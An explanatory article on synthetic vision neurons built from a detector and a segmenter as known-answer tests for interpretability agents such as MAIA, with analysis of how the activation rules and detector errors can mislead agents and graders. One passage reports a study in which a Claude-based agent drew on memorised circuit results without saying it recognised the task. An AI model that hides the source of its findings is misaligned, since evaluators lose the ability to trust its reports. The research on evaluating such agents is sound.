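# Synthetic vision neurons with known selectivity as tests for multimodal interpretability agents

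## Why test an interpretability agent on a neuron with a known answer

A synthetic vision neuron is a unit that takes an image and returns a number. Its builders assemble it from off-the-shelf detection and segmentation models so that the number is high only when the image shows something they chose in advance. Researchers use these units to test interpretability agents, which are AI systems that run experiments on other AI models and describe their findings in words. Because the builders know what the unit responds to, they can compare the agent's description with the right answer. Neurons in ordinary trained networks don't come with a known answer, which causes most of the difficulty in judging interpretability agents. Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues built 85 synthetic neurons at MIT to test an agent called MAIA (*A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent*, 2024).

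### Neurons, activation and exemplars

A neural network for vision, such as one that sorts photographs into categories, passes an image through many layers of simple numerical operations. Each layer is made up of neurons. A neuron responds to an image with a number, called its activation, and a higher number means a stronger response. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) defines a "unit" more broadly, as any function that turns the network's input into a single number. An artificial unit built outside any trained network fits this definition, so it can stand in for a neuron.

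In convolutional networks, which much of this research studies, a neuron computes a value at every location of the image. These values form a grid called the neuron's activation map. The map shows which part of the image the neuron responded to, and its largest value can serve as the neuron's activation for the whole image.

Many neurons in vision networks become selective during training, without anyone assigning their responses. A neuron's selectivity is what it responds to and under which conditions. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) describes a unit that detects table lamps in a network trained only to classify places. The conditions can matter as much as the object. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2022) shows a neuron in another scene classifier that activates on patches of grass only when animals are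 nearby. Anyone who labelled it "grass" would wrongly expect it to activate on grass without animals.

The usual way to get a first look at a neuron is to run a large collection of images through the network and keep the ones that activate it most. These are its exemplars. Hernandez and colleagues write the activation of neuron $i$ on input $x$ as $f_i(x)$ and define the exemplar set as

$$E_i = \{x : f_i(x) > \eta_i\},$$

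where $\eta_i$ is a threshold. In practice they keep 15 images per neuron, each with a mask that marks the regions where the activation exceeded the neuron's 99th percentile.

### From a fixed list of words to an agent that experiments

Someone still has to say what a neuron's exemplars have in common. Network Dissection automated this with a fixed vocabulary. Bau and colleagues merged several datasets in which people had marked, mostly pixel by pixel, where each object, part, material, texture or colour appears. For each neuron, they kept only the regions where its activation was in the top 0.5 percent. They then compared those regions with the marked regions for each of 1,197 concepts, dividing the area the two share by the area that either covers. The best-matching concept became the neuron's label if its score exceeded 0.04. Among units that human raters could interpret in one such network,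 the raters accepted 71 percent of the automatic labels in the last convolutional layer and 37 percent in the first, where the vocabulary had too few colours and textures. Bau and colleagues point out that a neuron scores badly if it responds to something missing from the list.

MILAN, the method that Hernandez and colleagues introduced, replaced the list with free text. They showed the exemplars of about 20,000 neurons from seven vision models to paid annotators, three for each neuron, and asked for one sentence on what the highlighted regions had in common. From these sentences they trained one model to estimate $p(d \mid E)$, the probability that a person would describe exemplar set $E$ with the words $d$, and another to estimate $p(d)$, the probability that a person would use those words for any neuron at all. MILAN then looks for the description with the highest value of

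$$\log p(d \mid E) - \lambda \log p(d),$$

with $\lambda$ set to 0.2. The second term counts against stock phrases that would suit almost any neuron, so the search favours specific descriptions. It still goes wrong in odd ways. MILAN labelled one neuron that responds to brass instruments "noodle dishes", and for a neuron that responds to dog faces and cupcakes it missed the cupcakes. *CoSy* (2024), a later paper on evaluating such descriptions, adds that the need for a hand-labelled collection limits MILAN on tasks beyond that collection.

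A deeper limit is that MILAN works only from the exemplars. The grass neuron's fifteen pictures of grass near animals fit "grass" just as well as "grass near animals". A picture of a lawn with no animal on it would decide between the two, but it cannot be an exemplar because the neuron does not respond to it. The project page for MIT CSAIL's *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (MAIA) accordingly classes this sort of one-shot labelling as a way to generate hypotheses that then need testing.

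An interpretability agent does that testing itself. It is a language model, or a vision-language model that also takes images, with access to the model under study and a way to produce new inputs. MAIA, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4V, proposes an explanation, makes or alters images to test it, reads the activations and revises the explanation until it settles on one. For the grass neuron, it could request an image of an empty lawn. The approach is still in use. In *AnyBottle* (2026), a paper on choosing the visual concepts a model needs, a MAIA agent labels concepts and is instructed to conclude after 25 rounds. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, lists automated interpretability as one of six research orientations and discusses governance concerns and guardrails for it in a separate part.

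### What can serve as the answer key

If an agent reports that a neuron responds to grass near animals, researchers can't check the report against a known answer, because training doesn't label neurons. They have instead checked such reports against the neuron's behaviour or a human expert's description of the same neuron.

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) sets out two ways to check a description of a language model neuron against the neuron's behaviour. The observational check tests whether the neuron activates on all and only the inputs that refer to the concept. The words "all and only" matter most here, because it is easy to test half of the claim and believe one has tested the whole. The other check treats the description as a claim about the neuron's causal role and tests it by intervening on the neuron.

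Oikarinen and colleagues give a small example with six pictures, of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, and a neuron that activates on the dogs and the cat. A judge who sees only the three activating pictures will give "animal" and "pet" the same perfect score, because both fit all three. Over all six pictures, "animal" covers six and the neuron activates on three, so the overlap is 3/6, or 0.5, while "pet" scores 1. Oikarinen and colleagues note that the same error can occur with a neuron that depends on context, because if it responds to flying birds, "bird" is too general, but the top images will never show this. With a real neuron, someone has to think of the images on which the description should fail, such as an empty lawn for "grass", or a wrong description will pass.

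*Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) reports problems with using human descriptions as the answer key. It studies circuit analysis in language models, which explains how the parts of a model involved in a task each contribute to it. In one task, the model should complete a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Haklay and colleagues built an agent on Claude Opus 4.1 and gave it the components that matter for each of six tasks from the published literature. They then had a second model, GPT-5, match the agent's explanations to those of the human researchers, and the agent's scores looked competitive.

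One disagreement concerned a component of the model Pythia-160M. A published analysis had called it a "previous-token head", meaning that it attends to the word or word fragment just before the current one. But in the agent's experiments on 150 text samples, the previous token received the most attention in only 42 percent of cases. An agent that declines to call this component a previous-token head loses a mark, even though its description may be the better one.

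The other problem was that Claude could draw on memory. When Haklay and colleagues asked it about the circuit for the "Mary and John" task, without any experiments, it listed the components by layer and number and gave the function of each. During the analysis, Claude had not mentioned that it recognised the task, and most of its explanations avoided the original paper's terminology, so a reader of the transcripts would have had little reason to suspect recall. To see how much the recall mattered, Haklay and colleagues mixed scrambled results into the experimental evidence. Accuracy barely changed at moderate levels of noise but fell substantially once more than 70 percent of the results were scrambled, so memory alone cannot account for the scores. The stable accuracy at moderate noise could reflect either memory or an ability to recover the pattern from noisy data, and Haklay and colleagues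 leave both possibilities open.

Their comparison also did not reward investigation. A simpler system that received a fixed batch of results and could not run its own experiments scored about as well as the agent.

The memory problem is probably smaller for neurons in vision models. Haklay and colleagues worked with a handful of well-known circuits, whereas few people have written about, say, unit 122 in layer 4 of an image classifier. But the descriptions are still subjective. Hernandez and colleagues measured how far their annotators agreed when they described the same exemplars, using a similarity score on which identical sentences get 1. The averages for the seven models ran from 0.17 to 0.27. Differences in wording explain only some of this disagreement. For one neuron, the three annotators wrote "long, thin objects", "brown snakes" and "chains, poles and animals", so an agent that agreed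 with one of them would contradict another.

### Planting the answer

Researchers can avoid this problem by building the neuron themselves. If they choose the label first and design the neuron's behaviour to match it, they know the correct answer without having to interpret the neuron. A new neuron also has no published description that a model could have memorised, at least until its builders publish their list of labels.

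Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) had already tried this on a small scale at OpenAI, with 19 "neuron puzzles" in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. In *FIND*, Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2023) turned the idea into a benchmark of more than 2,000 functions with known behaviour. An agent can call a function on any input and must then describe what the function does. About a thousand functions work on numbers and a thousand on strings of letters. The rest imitate parts of a language model, and some of these are synthetic neurons for words.

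To build one, Schwettmann and colleagues choose a concept, for instance road transport, and instruct a language model, Vicuna-13B, to answer 1 if an input word is associated with the concept and 0 if it is not. The neuron's activation is the share of probability that Vicuna gives to the answer 1,

$$s = \frac{p_1}{p_0 + p_1}.$$

They then checked that the functions responded to their planted concepts. Across all 140 concepts, words that people had associated with the concept scored 0.85 on average, and words from other concepts scored 0.08. The function for road transport returned 0.98 for "car", 0.41 for "bicycle" and almost zero for "boat". An agent running on GPT-4 tried animals, emotions and then a series of vehicles, and concluded that the function was selective for ground transportation vehicles. There are also 60 neurons that respond to either of two concepts, and functions with a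 planted exception, such as one that returns the capital of any country outside Asia.

The best agent, GPT-4 in 2023, failed to describe 48 percent of the functions adequately. That rate is weak evidence about current models, but the pattern of failure is still instructive. For word neurons, a judge model used the agent's description to pick the matching word out of three, so guessing would succeed a third of the time. GPT-4 scored 0.56 when it had to find the concept with no prepared words. It scored 0.89 when it read ten prepared words with their activations, two of them related to the concept, and ran no experiments. Adding experiments left the score at 0.89. On its own, the agent tended to start with words like "apple", "dog" and "car", which reveal nothing about a neuron for arachnids. On functions that map one thing to another, some with a planted exception, it scored 0.74 with prepared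 examples alone and 0.92 with examples and experiments. So experiments seem to help where the behaviour has more structure than a short list of examples can show, although agents also missed exceptions that covered only a small part of the inputs.

Images make the agent's task harder. Unlike the word "dog", a photograph of a dog also contains the ground, the light, and perhaps a collar and somebody's hand, and a high activation does not show which of these caused it. The agent has to take in images as well as text, and it needs a way to change one element of a picture while keeping the rest, which the text-only agents in FIND lacked. Images also make the synthetic neuron harder to build. A language model can judge whether a word belongs to a concept, but a vision neuron has to detect the concept in pixels, so the known answer is only as reliable as the detector.

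One unit on the MIT list responds to a dog only when a leash is also present. It should not respond to a loose dog or to a leash on a hook. Its exemplars should all show dogs on leashes, so "dog" would be a fair description of every one. An agent that generates more dog images may well get leashes in only some of them, and it could attribute the uneven activations to breed, pose or a badly drawn dog. To find the leash condition, the agent would have to suspect it and then compare the same dog with and without a leash. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) includes a later test with the same structure, using a detector that depends on a car being in an urban setting. In both cases the builders put the condition there themselves, so they can check whether the agent finds it.

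## Building a single-concept neuron from a detector and a segmenter

The dog-and-leash unit joins two detections, but a single-concept neuron, which Rott Shaham and colleagues call monosemantic, needs only one. They built the single-concept neuron by chaining two existing models. Grounding DINO, a detector, takes an image and some text and draws boxes around the parts of the image that match the text. SAM, the Segment Anything Model that Meta released in 2023, takes a box and traces the outline of the object inside it.

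For a unit with the label "frog", one call runs as follows:

1. The image and the word "frog" go into Grounding DINO, which proposes boxes and gives each one a score for how well it matches the word.
2. The unit discards every box that scores below a threshold.
3. SAM turns each remaining box into a mask that covers the object.
4. The unit merges the masks and dilates them, which means widening them at the edges, so that the result looks more like a real neuron's activation map.
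5. The unit returns the detector's score as its activation, along with a copy of the image that highlights the masked region.

MAIA receives a number and a highlighted image from a synthetic neuron, just as it does from a neuron in a trained network, so it can investigate both with the same tools and procedure.

### How the detector matches a word to a region

Older detectors can find only the categories on a fixed list. *Grounding DINO* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) adds a language input to one such detector, DINO, so that it accepts any text. One network turns the image into feature vectors, typically more than 10,000, each describing a patch of the image. Another turns the text into one vector for each word or word fragment. The two sets of vectors then exchange information through several layers of attention, which updates each vector with a weighted mix of others. The image vectors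 therefore already depend on the text when the detector begins to predict boxes.

It next chooses where to look. If the rows of $X_I$ are the patch vectors and the rows of $X_T$ are the word vectors, the detector computes

$$\mathrm{Top}_{900}\big(\max\nolimits_{\text{words}}\, X_I X_T^{\top}\big).$$

Each entry of $X_I X_T^{\top}$ is a dot product, which is large when a patch and a word match well. The detector keeps the best match for each patch and picks the 900 patches with the highest values. Six further layers refine these 900 candidates into boxes, consulting the image and the text again at each layer. At the end, the detector compares each candidate's vector $q$ with each word's vector $t$ and converts the result into a score between 0 and 1,

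$$s = \sigma(q \cdot t),$$

where $\sigma$ is a function that squeezes any number into that range.

The selection step ranks image patches by how well they match the word and keeps the top 900. Even a photograph of an empty car park therefore yields 900 candidates for "frog", and only the final score and the threshold keep them out of the result.

Rott Shaham and colleagues used the thresholds that the detector's developers recommend, 0.3 for what they call bounding box accuracy and 0.25 for text similarity. The first name is a little misleading, because Grounding DINO does not separately estimate how well a box fits its object, and both thresholds apply to the match between boxes and words. The usual implementation keeps a box if its best match with any word exceeds 0.3, and includes a word in that box's label if the word's own match exceeds 0.25. Almost all the single-concept labels are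 one word long, and for these the 0.3 threshold determines nearly all the results. For the concept "frog", the detector would miss a frog that scores 0.29 and wrongly detect a toad or a crumpled green bag that scores 0.31.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their detector, Grounding DINO, sometimes produces false positives. It also does worse on uncommon things. On LVIS, a benchmark with more than 1,000 categories, a small version had an average precision of 32.7 on frequent categories and 18.1 on rare ones. Average precision is a score out of 100 that rises when a detector finds objects and falls when it draws wrong boxes. The detector also has trouble with longer descriptions. On three image sets where each phrase describes one particular object, a small version with no training on such phrases picked the right object between 50 and 67 percent of the time. A builder who wants a reliable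 unit should therefore choose a common concept with a short name. Most of the MAIA labels meet both conditions.

### From a box to an activation

SAM cannot correct Grounding DINO's false alarms, because it never receives the word "frog". If Grounding DINO draws a box around a toad, SAM outlines the toad. SAM can also add its own errors, because a prompt often fits more than one object. *SAM 3* (Carion, Gustafson and colleagues, 2025), a paper on a later model from the same family, gives the example of a click on a bicycle tyre, which could mean the tyre or the whole bicycle. A box around a neck has the same problem, since it will probably contain some chin and collar.

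A bad mask changes what the agent sees highlighted but not the activation, which comes from the detector. This probably matters most for labels that don't name an object. Grounding DINO can respond to "blue" only with boxes, and SAM tends to fill a box with a whole object, so a unit for blue may highlight an entire car, including the tyres and windows. The agent then has to work out from the activations that the unit responds to the colour rather than to cars.

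Rott Shaham and colleagues don't explain how they compute a single activation when the detector finds several boxes in one image. MAIA's interface defines a neuron's activation as its maximum over the image, so presumably the best-scoring box sets the value. On that reading, the activation measures the detector's confidence that the concept is present, regardless of how much of it there is, so one clear frog gets a higher activation than a pond full of half-hidden ones.

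The threshold also makes a synthetic neuron's activation change more abruptly than that of most real neurons. If no box passes the threshold, the activation is effectively zero. Suppose a frog by a pond scores 0.31. The agent replaces the pond with a lawn, and the score falls to 0.29, just below the threshold, so the activation drops from 0.31 to zero. The agent could reasonably conclude that the neuron activates only when water is present, even though the detector's confidence changed by only 0.02. Repeating the edit on several frogs would usually expose the mistake, but an agent that relies on one pair of images would have no way to detect it.

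### The labels and the exemplars

Rott Shaham and colleagues drew their labels from MILANNOTATIONS, the roughly 60,000 human annotations that Hernandez and colleagues used to train MILAN. The synthetic neurons therefore represent concepts that people had already noticed in real ones. The single-concept labels include animals (bird, frog, snake), body parts (eyes, paws, tail), clothes, vehicles, parts of buildings, colours, and a few shapes and patterns such as "circle", "spiral" and "stripes".

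Some of these words are ambiguous. "Orange" could mean the fruit or the colour, and "light" could mean a lamp or brightness. The unit's behaviour therefore depends on how Grounding DINO treats the word. If it draws boxes around both oranges and traffic cones, an agent that reports only the fruit will still look right to anyone who takes "orange" to mean the fruit.

The size of the set is slightly uncertain. The main text of the MAIA paper gives it as 85 neurons, but the lists in the appendix contain 88:

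| Type of synthetic neuron | Number in the appendix | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Single-concept | 45 | frog |
| Either-or (responds if at least one of two concepts is present) | 24 | dog or car |
| Context-gated (responds to one concept only when another is present) | 19 | dog, if there is a leash |

The main text also mentions a unit for "trains or instruments", but the appendix has no such pair, so the two may describe slightly different versions of the set. Rott Shaham and colleagues have since released the neurons with MAIA's code. Users select a neuron by type and index number, or load a file that runs all of them. A difference of three neurons could hardly change the overall results, but anyone who repeats the test should state which neurons they ran.

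Rott Shaham and colleagues also give each neuron 15 exemplars, the images that activate it most in CC3M, a collection of about three million captioned web images. For neurons in trained networks, MAIA takes its exemplars from ImageNet. The frog neuron's exemplars are the 15 CC3M images in which Grounding DINO is most confident of a frog, so they should mostly be clear, typical pictures. Doubtful cases score much closer to the threshold, so an agent is unlikely to learn about them from the exemplars and has to find them by experiment.

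### When the unit does not follow its label

A synthetic neuron is labeled with the word its builders chose, but it responds to whatever makes Grounding DINO give that word a high score. For most images, this matches the word's meaning. When it doesn't, the ground-truth label misdescribes the neuron, and an agent that describes the neuron correctly can receive a lower score.

Here is how that could happen with the unit for "snake". The scores are invented for illustration.

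| Test image | Detector's score | Unit's activation | Should it activate, going by the label? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python on sand | 0.71 | 0.71 | yes |
| Coiled garden hose | 0.46 | 0.46 | no |
| Coiled rope | 0.38 | 0.38 | no |
| Hose laid out straight | 0.17 | 0 | no |
| Small snake among dead leaves | 0.27 | 0 | yes |

The exemplars show 15 snakes, so the agent tests whether the unit responds to the coiled shape. It generates images of a coiled hose and a coiled rope, and both activate the unit. An image of a straight hose does not. The agent reports "snakes, and coiled objects that resemble them, such as hoses and ropes", which describes this unit accurately. A second method uses only the exemplars and reports "snakes". A judge asked which description is closer to the label "snake" will choose the second.

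The agent lost because it tested the unit thoroughly. If it had stopped after a few more snakes, it would not have found the hose, and its answer would have matched the answer key. This kind of error in the key therefore penalises thorough agents more than those that run fewer experiments. It would do less harm if the evaluation made new images from the agent's description and measured the unit's responses to them, because a picture of a hose would activate the unit.

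Rott Shaham and colleagues partly addressed this worry by checking by hand that Grounding DINO and SAM can consistently segment every concept in the set. That rules out labels that the detector can't handle at all, and it makes frequent misses unlikely. But they report no error rates, and a check that the models can segment snakes needs only pictures that contain snakes, so it wouldn't reveal whether they also mistake a garden hose for a snake. FIND checked its word neurons more completely, measuring the average response both to words that belonged to the planted concept (0.85) and to words from other concepts (0.08). The same two averages for each vision neuron, over images with and without its concept, would show how far to trust its label.

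There is some evidence on how Grounding DINO behaves when the concept is absent. Carion and colleagues built a benchmark of about 169,000 pairs of an image and a short phrase. In 84 percent of the pairs the phrase names something that isn't in the image, and many of these are hard negatives, phrases chosen because a detector is likely to fall for them. To score whether a model correctly judges the concept present or absent, they used the Matthews correlation coefficient,

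$$\mathrm{MCC} = \frac{TP \cdot TN - FP \cdot FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}},$$

where $TP$ and $TN$ count the correct "present" and "absent" judgements, $FP$ the false alarms and $FN$ the misses. A perfect model scores 1, and guessing scores about 0. Take a detector that finds the snake in 90 out of 100 pictures with a snake, but also reports one in 40 out of 100 pictures without. Its coefficient is only 0.52. Someone who looked only at the snake pictures would think it was working well.

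On this benchmark a small version of Grounding DINO scored 0.15. SAM 3 scored 0.82, and people scored an estimated 0.94.

The 0.15 figure doesn't measure the reliability of the MAIA units. The benchmark has more than 50,000 phrases, many of them far more obscure than "snake" or "hat", and Rott Shaham and colleagues don't specify which version of Grounding DINO they used. They also filtered their concepts with a hand check, and nobody did this for Grounding DINO on the benchmark. Still, the result is a reason to worry about false alarms in particular. An agent that investigates properly will deliberately generate near misses, such as a wolf for a dog unit or a hose for a snake unit, and these resemble the benchmark's hard negatives much more than a random photograph.

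In the same experiment, Carion and colleagues found that Grounding DINO did much better when they gave it many phrases at once, and the score of 0.15 comes from a run with 30 phrases at a time. A single-concept neuron has only its own label as a prompt. A plausible explanation is that a detector given only "dog" has no other label to match to a wolf, so adding a few distractor words to the prompt might reduce false alarms. They also searched for the best threshold for each detector and settled on 0.4 for the small version of Grounding DINO and 0.2 for a larger one. The default of 0.3 may therefore have been too lenient for the small version and too strict for the larger one. Changing the threshold changes which images activate the neuron, even though its label stays the same.

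### Concepts that text cannot plant

A synthetic neuron can be selective only for things that a detector can find from a description. Rott Shaham and colleagues name two kinds of selectivity in real neurons that their method can't reproduce. Some neurons perform low-level operations such as detecting edges, and others respond to a visual similarity between otherwise unlike things, such as the wheel-and-spoke pattern shared by flower petals and bicycle tyres. The instructions they give MAIA include "curved rims of cylindrical objects" as an example of a good label for a neuron, but none of the synthetic neurons is that specific. A high score on the set is therefore evidence that an agent can identify neurons for concepts with short, familiar names, but much weaker evidence that it could recognise a neuron for curved rims.

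Edge detection seems the easier gap to fill. Simple filters that respond to edges have long existed, and a filter's formula determines its behaviour exactly. One could wrap such a filter in the same interface and skip the detector. The answer key would be more reliable than for any of the 45 single-concept neurons.

For patterns that need a detector, Rott Shaham and colleagues suggested that a single model that segments directly from text might support richer labels. SAM 3 is a model of this type. It takes a short noun phrase and returns a mask for every matching object, without handing a box from one model to another. Carion and colleagues trained it on data with 4 million different phrases, including hard negatives. They also split its score into two parts:

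$$p(\text{box matches phrase}) = p(\text{box matches} \mid \text{phrase present}) \times p(\text{phrase present}).$$

The second factor is a single number for the whole image. It would make a natural activation for a synthetic neuron, because the activation should track whether the concept is present. In Grounding DINO, by contrast, only the scores of individual boxes indicate whether a frog is present.

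SAM 3 widens the range of concepts, mainly to rarer nouns and nouns with an attribute, such as "striped cat". But Carion and colleagues report that it can't handle phrases with more than one or two attributes and struggles with specialised categories outside its training data, such as types of aircraft. They handled longer descriptions better by having a language model break them into short phrases, run SAM 3 on each and inspect the masks. A synthetic neuron built that way could have a much richer label, but its response would depend on a language model's judgement about each image, which would make the correct answer harder to guarantee.

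The wheel-and-spoke pattern remains difficult. Carion and colleagues show SAM 3 responding to the phrase "large circular shape", but with two competing readings of what the phrase covers. The model also accepts a box around an example instead of words. But the box marks something in the image being analyzed, so it can't define a concept for images an agent hasn't generated yet. SAM 3.1, which Meta released in March 2026, tracks many objects in video faster, but that makes no difference here.

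Even a much better detector leaves some labels open to dispute, because people disagree about, for example, whether a particular vehicle counts as a Jeep. Carion and colleagues had three people independently annotate part of their benchmark, and the coefficient for presence between randomly chosen pairs of annotations was 0.87.

Rebuilding the 45 single-concept neurons with SAM 3 would take fairly little work, since the labels could stay the same. The model needs about 30 milliseconds per image on a current data-centre chip, so searching three million CC3M images for one neuron's exemplars would take about a day. Someone could then run the old and new versions of each neuron on the same images and look at the ones where only one version responds. In those cases at least one version doesn't match the label, and looking at the image would show which.

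## Combining two concepts: either-or and context-gated neurons

A test made only of single-concept neurons would be too easy, because many neurons in trained networks respond to more than one thing. Barez and colleagues recount studies which found that individual neurons often respond strongly to several seemingly unrelated concepts. Earlier methods for labelling neurons had assumed that at least some neurons stand for a single concept. Superposition partly explains the mixed responses, because a network represents more concepts than it has neurons and several concepts have to share one. *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025) shows a neuron that responds to both donuts and carrots. Other neurons respond to a concept only in a certain context, such as one that activates on grass near animals. Rott Shaham and colleagues imitated both behaviours with their either-or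 and context-gated neurons.

### Logical formulas for real neurons

The idea of describing a neuron by a combination of concepts is older than the MAIA set. Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, extended Network Dissection so that a neuron's label could be a logical formula instead of a single word. Their method builds the formula step by step:

1. It scores single concepts as Network Dissection does, but keeps the ten best matches instead of one.
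2. It joins each of the ten to every other concept with "and", "or" or "and not", scores the new formulas with the same overlap measure and again keeps the ten best.
3. It repeats the second step until the formulas reach a set length.

Mu and Andreas applied this method to the 512 neurons in the last convolutional layer of a scene classifier. The average score rose from 0.059 with single concepts to 0.099 with formulas of up to ten concepts. Network Dissection labeled one neuron "bullring". The longer formula for that neuron included pitches, volleyball courts, baseball fields and tennis courts but excluded football fields, so the neuron seems to detect sports grounds in general.

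Mu and Andreas then inspected 128 of the neurons by hand. They judged that 69 percent had learned a meaningful combination of concepts and that 31 percent responded to at least some unrelated concepts, such as bookcases and fire stations. Ten of the 88 meaningful neurons had the form "A and not B". One of these responds to water that isn't blue and contributes strongly to the classifier's prediction of "swimming hole". When they made the water in a picture blue, the prediction changed to "grotto".

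Some of the formulas look like context gates. The best three-concept formula for four of the neurons was "pillow or (bed and bedroom)". The "bed and bedroom" part holds only where a pixel has both labels. In the collection that Bau and colleagues assembled, a scene label such as "bedroom" applies to the whole image, so every pixel of a bed in a bedroom has both labels, while a bed in a furniture shop has only the "bed" label. This part of the formula therefore picks out beds only when they are in bedrooms. Another neuron's formula was "(dining room and table) or fire escape", which combines a context gate with an either-or, as none of the MAIA units does.

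This works only because one of the two labels covers the whole image. "Dog and leash" would hold only on pixels that belong to both the dog and the leash, and there are hardly any. The problem is worse in a recent version of the method. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025) replaced the human annotations with a segmentation model that accepts any list of concepts, so its masks come from the same general kind of tool as a synthetic neuron's. The user sorts the concepts into groups, such as objects and colours, and the model assigns each pixel to the most likely concept in each group. "Dog and brown" can then pick out brown dogs, but two objects in the same group can never share a pixel, so "dog and leash" would never match any pixels.

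The formulas are good evidence that real neurons combine concepts, but they are too unreliable to use as correct answers when testing an agent. Even with ten concepts, the average overlap is only about a tenth. La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023) warn in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* that simply allowing longer formulas can inflate the score. The search can also discard the start of the best formula, because it keeps only a few candidates at each step. In *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, La Rosa and Gilpin (2025) devised a search that is guaranteed to find the best formula under the usual restrictions. They found that 10 to 40 percent of the earlier formulas fell short of the best one when the concepts overlapped. The formulas also depend on whether people or a segmentation model labeled the pixels. In the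 open-vocabulary experiments, the two sets of formulas had only 56 percent of their concepts in common for the neurons' strongest activations. Synthetic neurons avoid these problems because their combinations are planted and therefore known in advance.

### The rules for the synthetic units

Let $s_A$ be the detector's confidence that concept A is in the image, and $s_B$ its confidence for concept B. A concept counts as present if the detector finds at least one box for it above the threshold. Rott Shaham and colleagues' either-or neuron then returns

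$$f_{A\,\text{or}\,B} = \begin{cases} s_A & \text{if only A is present} \\ s_B & \text{if only B is present} \\ \tfrac{1}{2}(s_A + s_B) & \text{if both are present} \\ 0 & \text{if neither is present.} \end{cases}$$

It highlights whichever concept it finds, and if it finds both, it merges their masks.

The context-gated neuron, which they write as A|B and call "conditional", returns

$$f_{A|B} = \begin{cases} s_A & \text{if both A and B are present} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

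and highlights A alone. Rott Shaham and colleagues don't state what the unit returns when B is missing. The zero here follows from their description of these neurons as ones that "only recognize a concept in presence of another concept". A later set of test detectors has a softer gate, which lowers the score when the context is missing instead of cutting it off.

Rott Shaham and colleagues also describe the context-gated type as a logical conjunction (an "and"). This correctly describes when the unit fires, since it needs both concepts, but the unit doesn't treat them alike as an ordinary "and" does. The unit for "dog, if there is a leash" returns the detector's confidence in the dog, as long as the leash passes the threshold. A clearer leash doesn't increase the output.

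The gate also ignores where the two concepts are. A loose dog in a hallway with a leash hanging on the wall should activate the unit just as well as a dog on a walk. Similarly, the listed unit "water, if there is blue" should respond to a brown river with a blue boat on it, as long as the detector finds the boat when it searches for "blue". A pixel-by-pixel "and" would pick out only blue water. An agent that answers "blue water" has identified both concepts but got the relation between them wrong.

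### Why the mean can mislead

Under the rule for images with both concepts, adding a second concept can lower the unit's activation. Suppose the detector gives the dog 0.8 and the car 0.4. The unit for "dog or car" returns those scores when each appears alone, and 0.6 when they appear together. An agent that starts with the dog and adds the car sees the activation fall from 0.8 to 0.6. It could reasonably conclude that cars suppress the neuron, although the unit is built to respond to them, because real neurons of the form "A and not B" do exist, as Mu and Andreas found. If the agent starts with the car and adds the dog, the activation rises from 0.4 to 0.6, which suggests instead that a second concept increases activation.

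The threshold makes this worse. Suppose the detector gives something car-like in the background of the dog picture a score of 0.29. That is below the threshold of 0.3, so the car doesn't count and the unit returns 0.8. If a small change to the image raises the car's score to 0.31, the unit returns the mean of 0.8 and 0.31, about 0.56. The activation drops by almost a third because the score for something the neuron responds to rose slightly.

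The highlighted image can help distinguish a second selected concept from a suppressing object. When both concepts are present, the unit merges their masks, so the car is highlighted along with the dog even though the activation has fallen. A suppressing object would not be highlighted. An agent that checks the mask as well as the activation should notice the conflict and test a car on its own. However, MAIA is instructed to update its hypotheses only if the activations are higher than in earlier experiments. An image with both concepts can never score higher than the better of the two would alone at the same confidence, so an agent that follows this instruction literally would overlook its most informative image.

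Returning the larger of the two scores would have avoided the problem. The picture of the dog and the car would get 0.8, and a faint car in the background would not change the score. This rule would probably also be more realistic. A neuron in a trained network adds up weighted inputs, so if dogs and cars each raise its activation, it should normally respond to both together at least as strongly as to either alone.

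Either-or neurons have a second problem, which changing the rule for combining scores wouldn't fix. Their exemplars mostly show whichever concept the detector scores higher. If 15 dog images score above 0.92 and no car image scores above 0.90, all 15 exemplars will show dogs. An agent would then start with no hint that cars matter, and would find out only if it happened to test one. That may partly explain why the agent in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* later found both planted attributes much less often when either one was enough to activate the detector than when both were required.

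### Four images that separate the types

Once an agent has identified two candidate concepts, it can test how they combine using four images: one with neither concept, one with only A, one with only B, and one with both. With the earlier scores of 0.8 for A and 0.4 for B, the four kinds of unit respond as follows.

| Image | "A" | "A or B" | "A given B" | "B given A" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
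| A only | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| B only | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Both | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Region highlighted when both are present | A | A and B | A | B |

The image with A alone separates the two gated units from the other two, and the image with B alone separates "A" from "A or B". The image with both concepts is needed to show that a gated unit responds to anything at all. All four units return zero for the image with neither concept, so it can't distinguish them, but it would reveal a neuron that responds to something else present in every image, such as a lawn.

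For the unit "dog or car", the four images could be an empty lawn, a dog on the lawn, a car on the lawn, and a dog next to a car. All but the empty lawn should activate it. For "dog, if there is a leash", the agent would replace the car with a leash lying on the grass, and only the image with both the dog and the leash should activate the unit.

"A given B" and "B given A" are harder to tell apart because they fire on exactly the same images. They return different numbers, 0.8 and 0.4, but an agent never sees the detector's separate scores for A and B, so it can't tell whether 0.8 is the score for A or for B. Only the mask distinguishes the two neurons within the four images. For example, the listed unit "ball, if there is a hand" doesn't respond to a ball on a table or to an empty hand. It responds to a hand holding a ball, and the mask highlights the ball. If the roles were reversed, the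 mask would highlight the hand instead.

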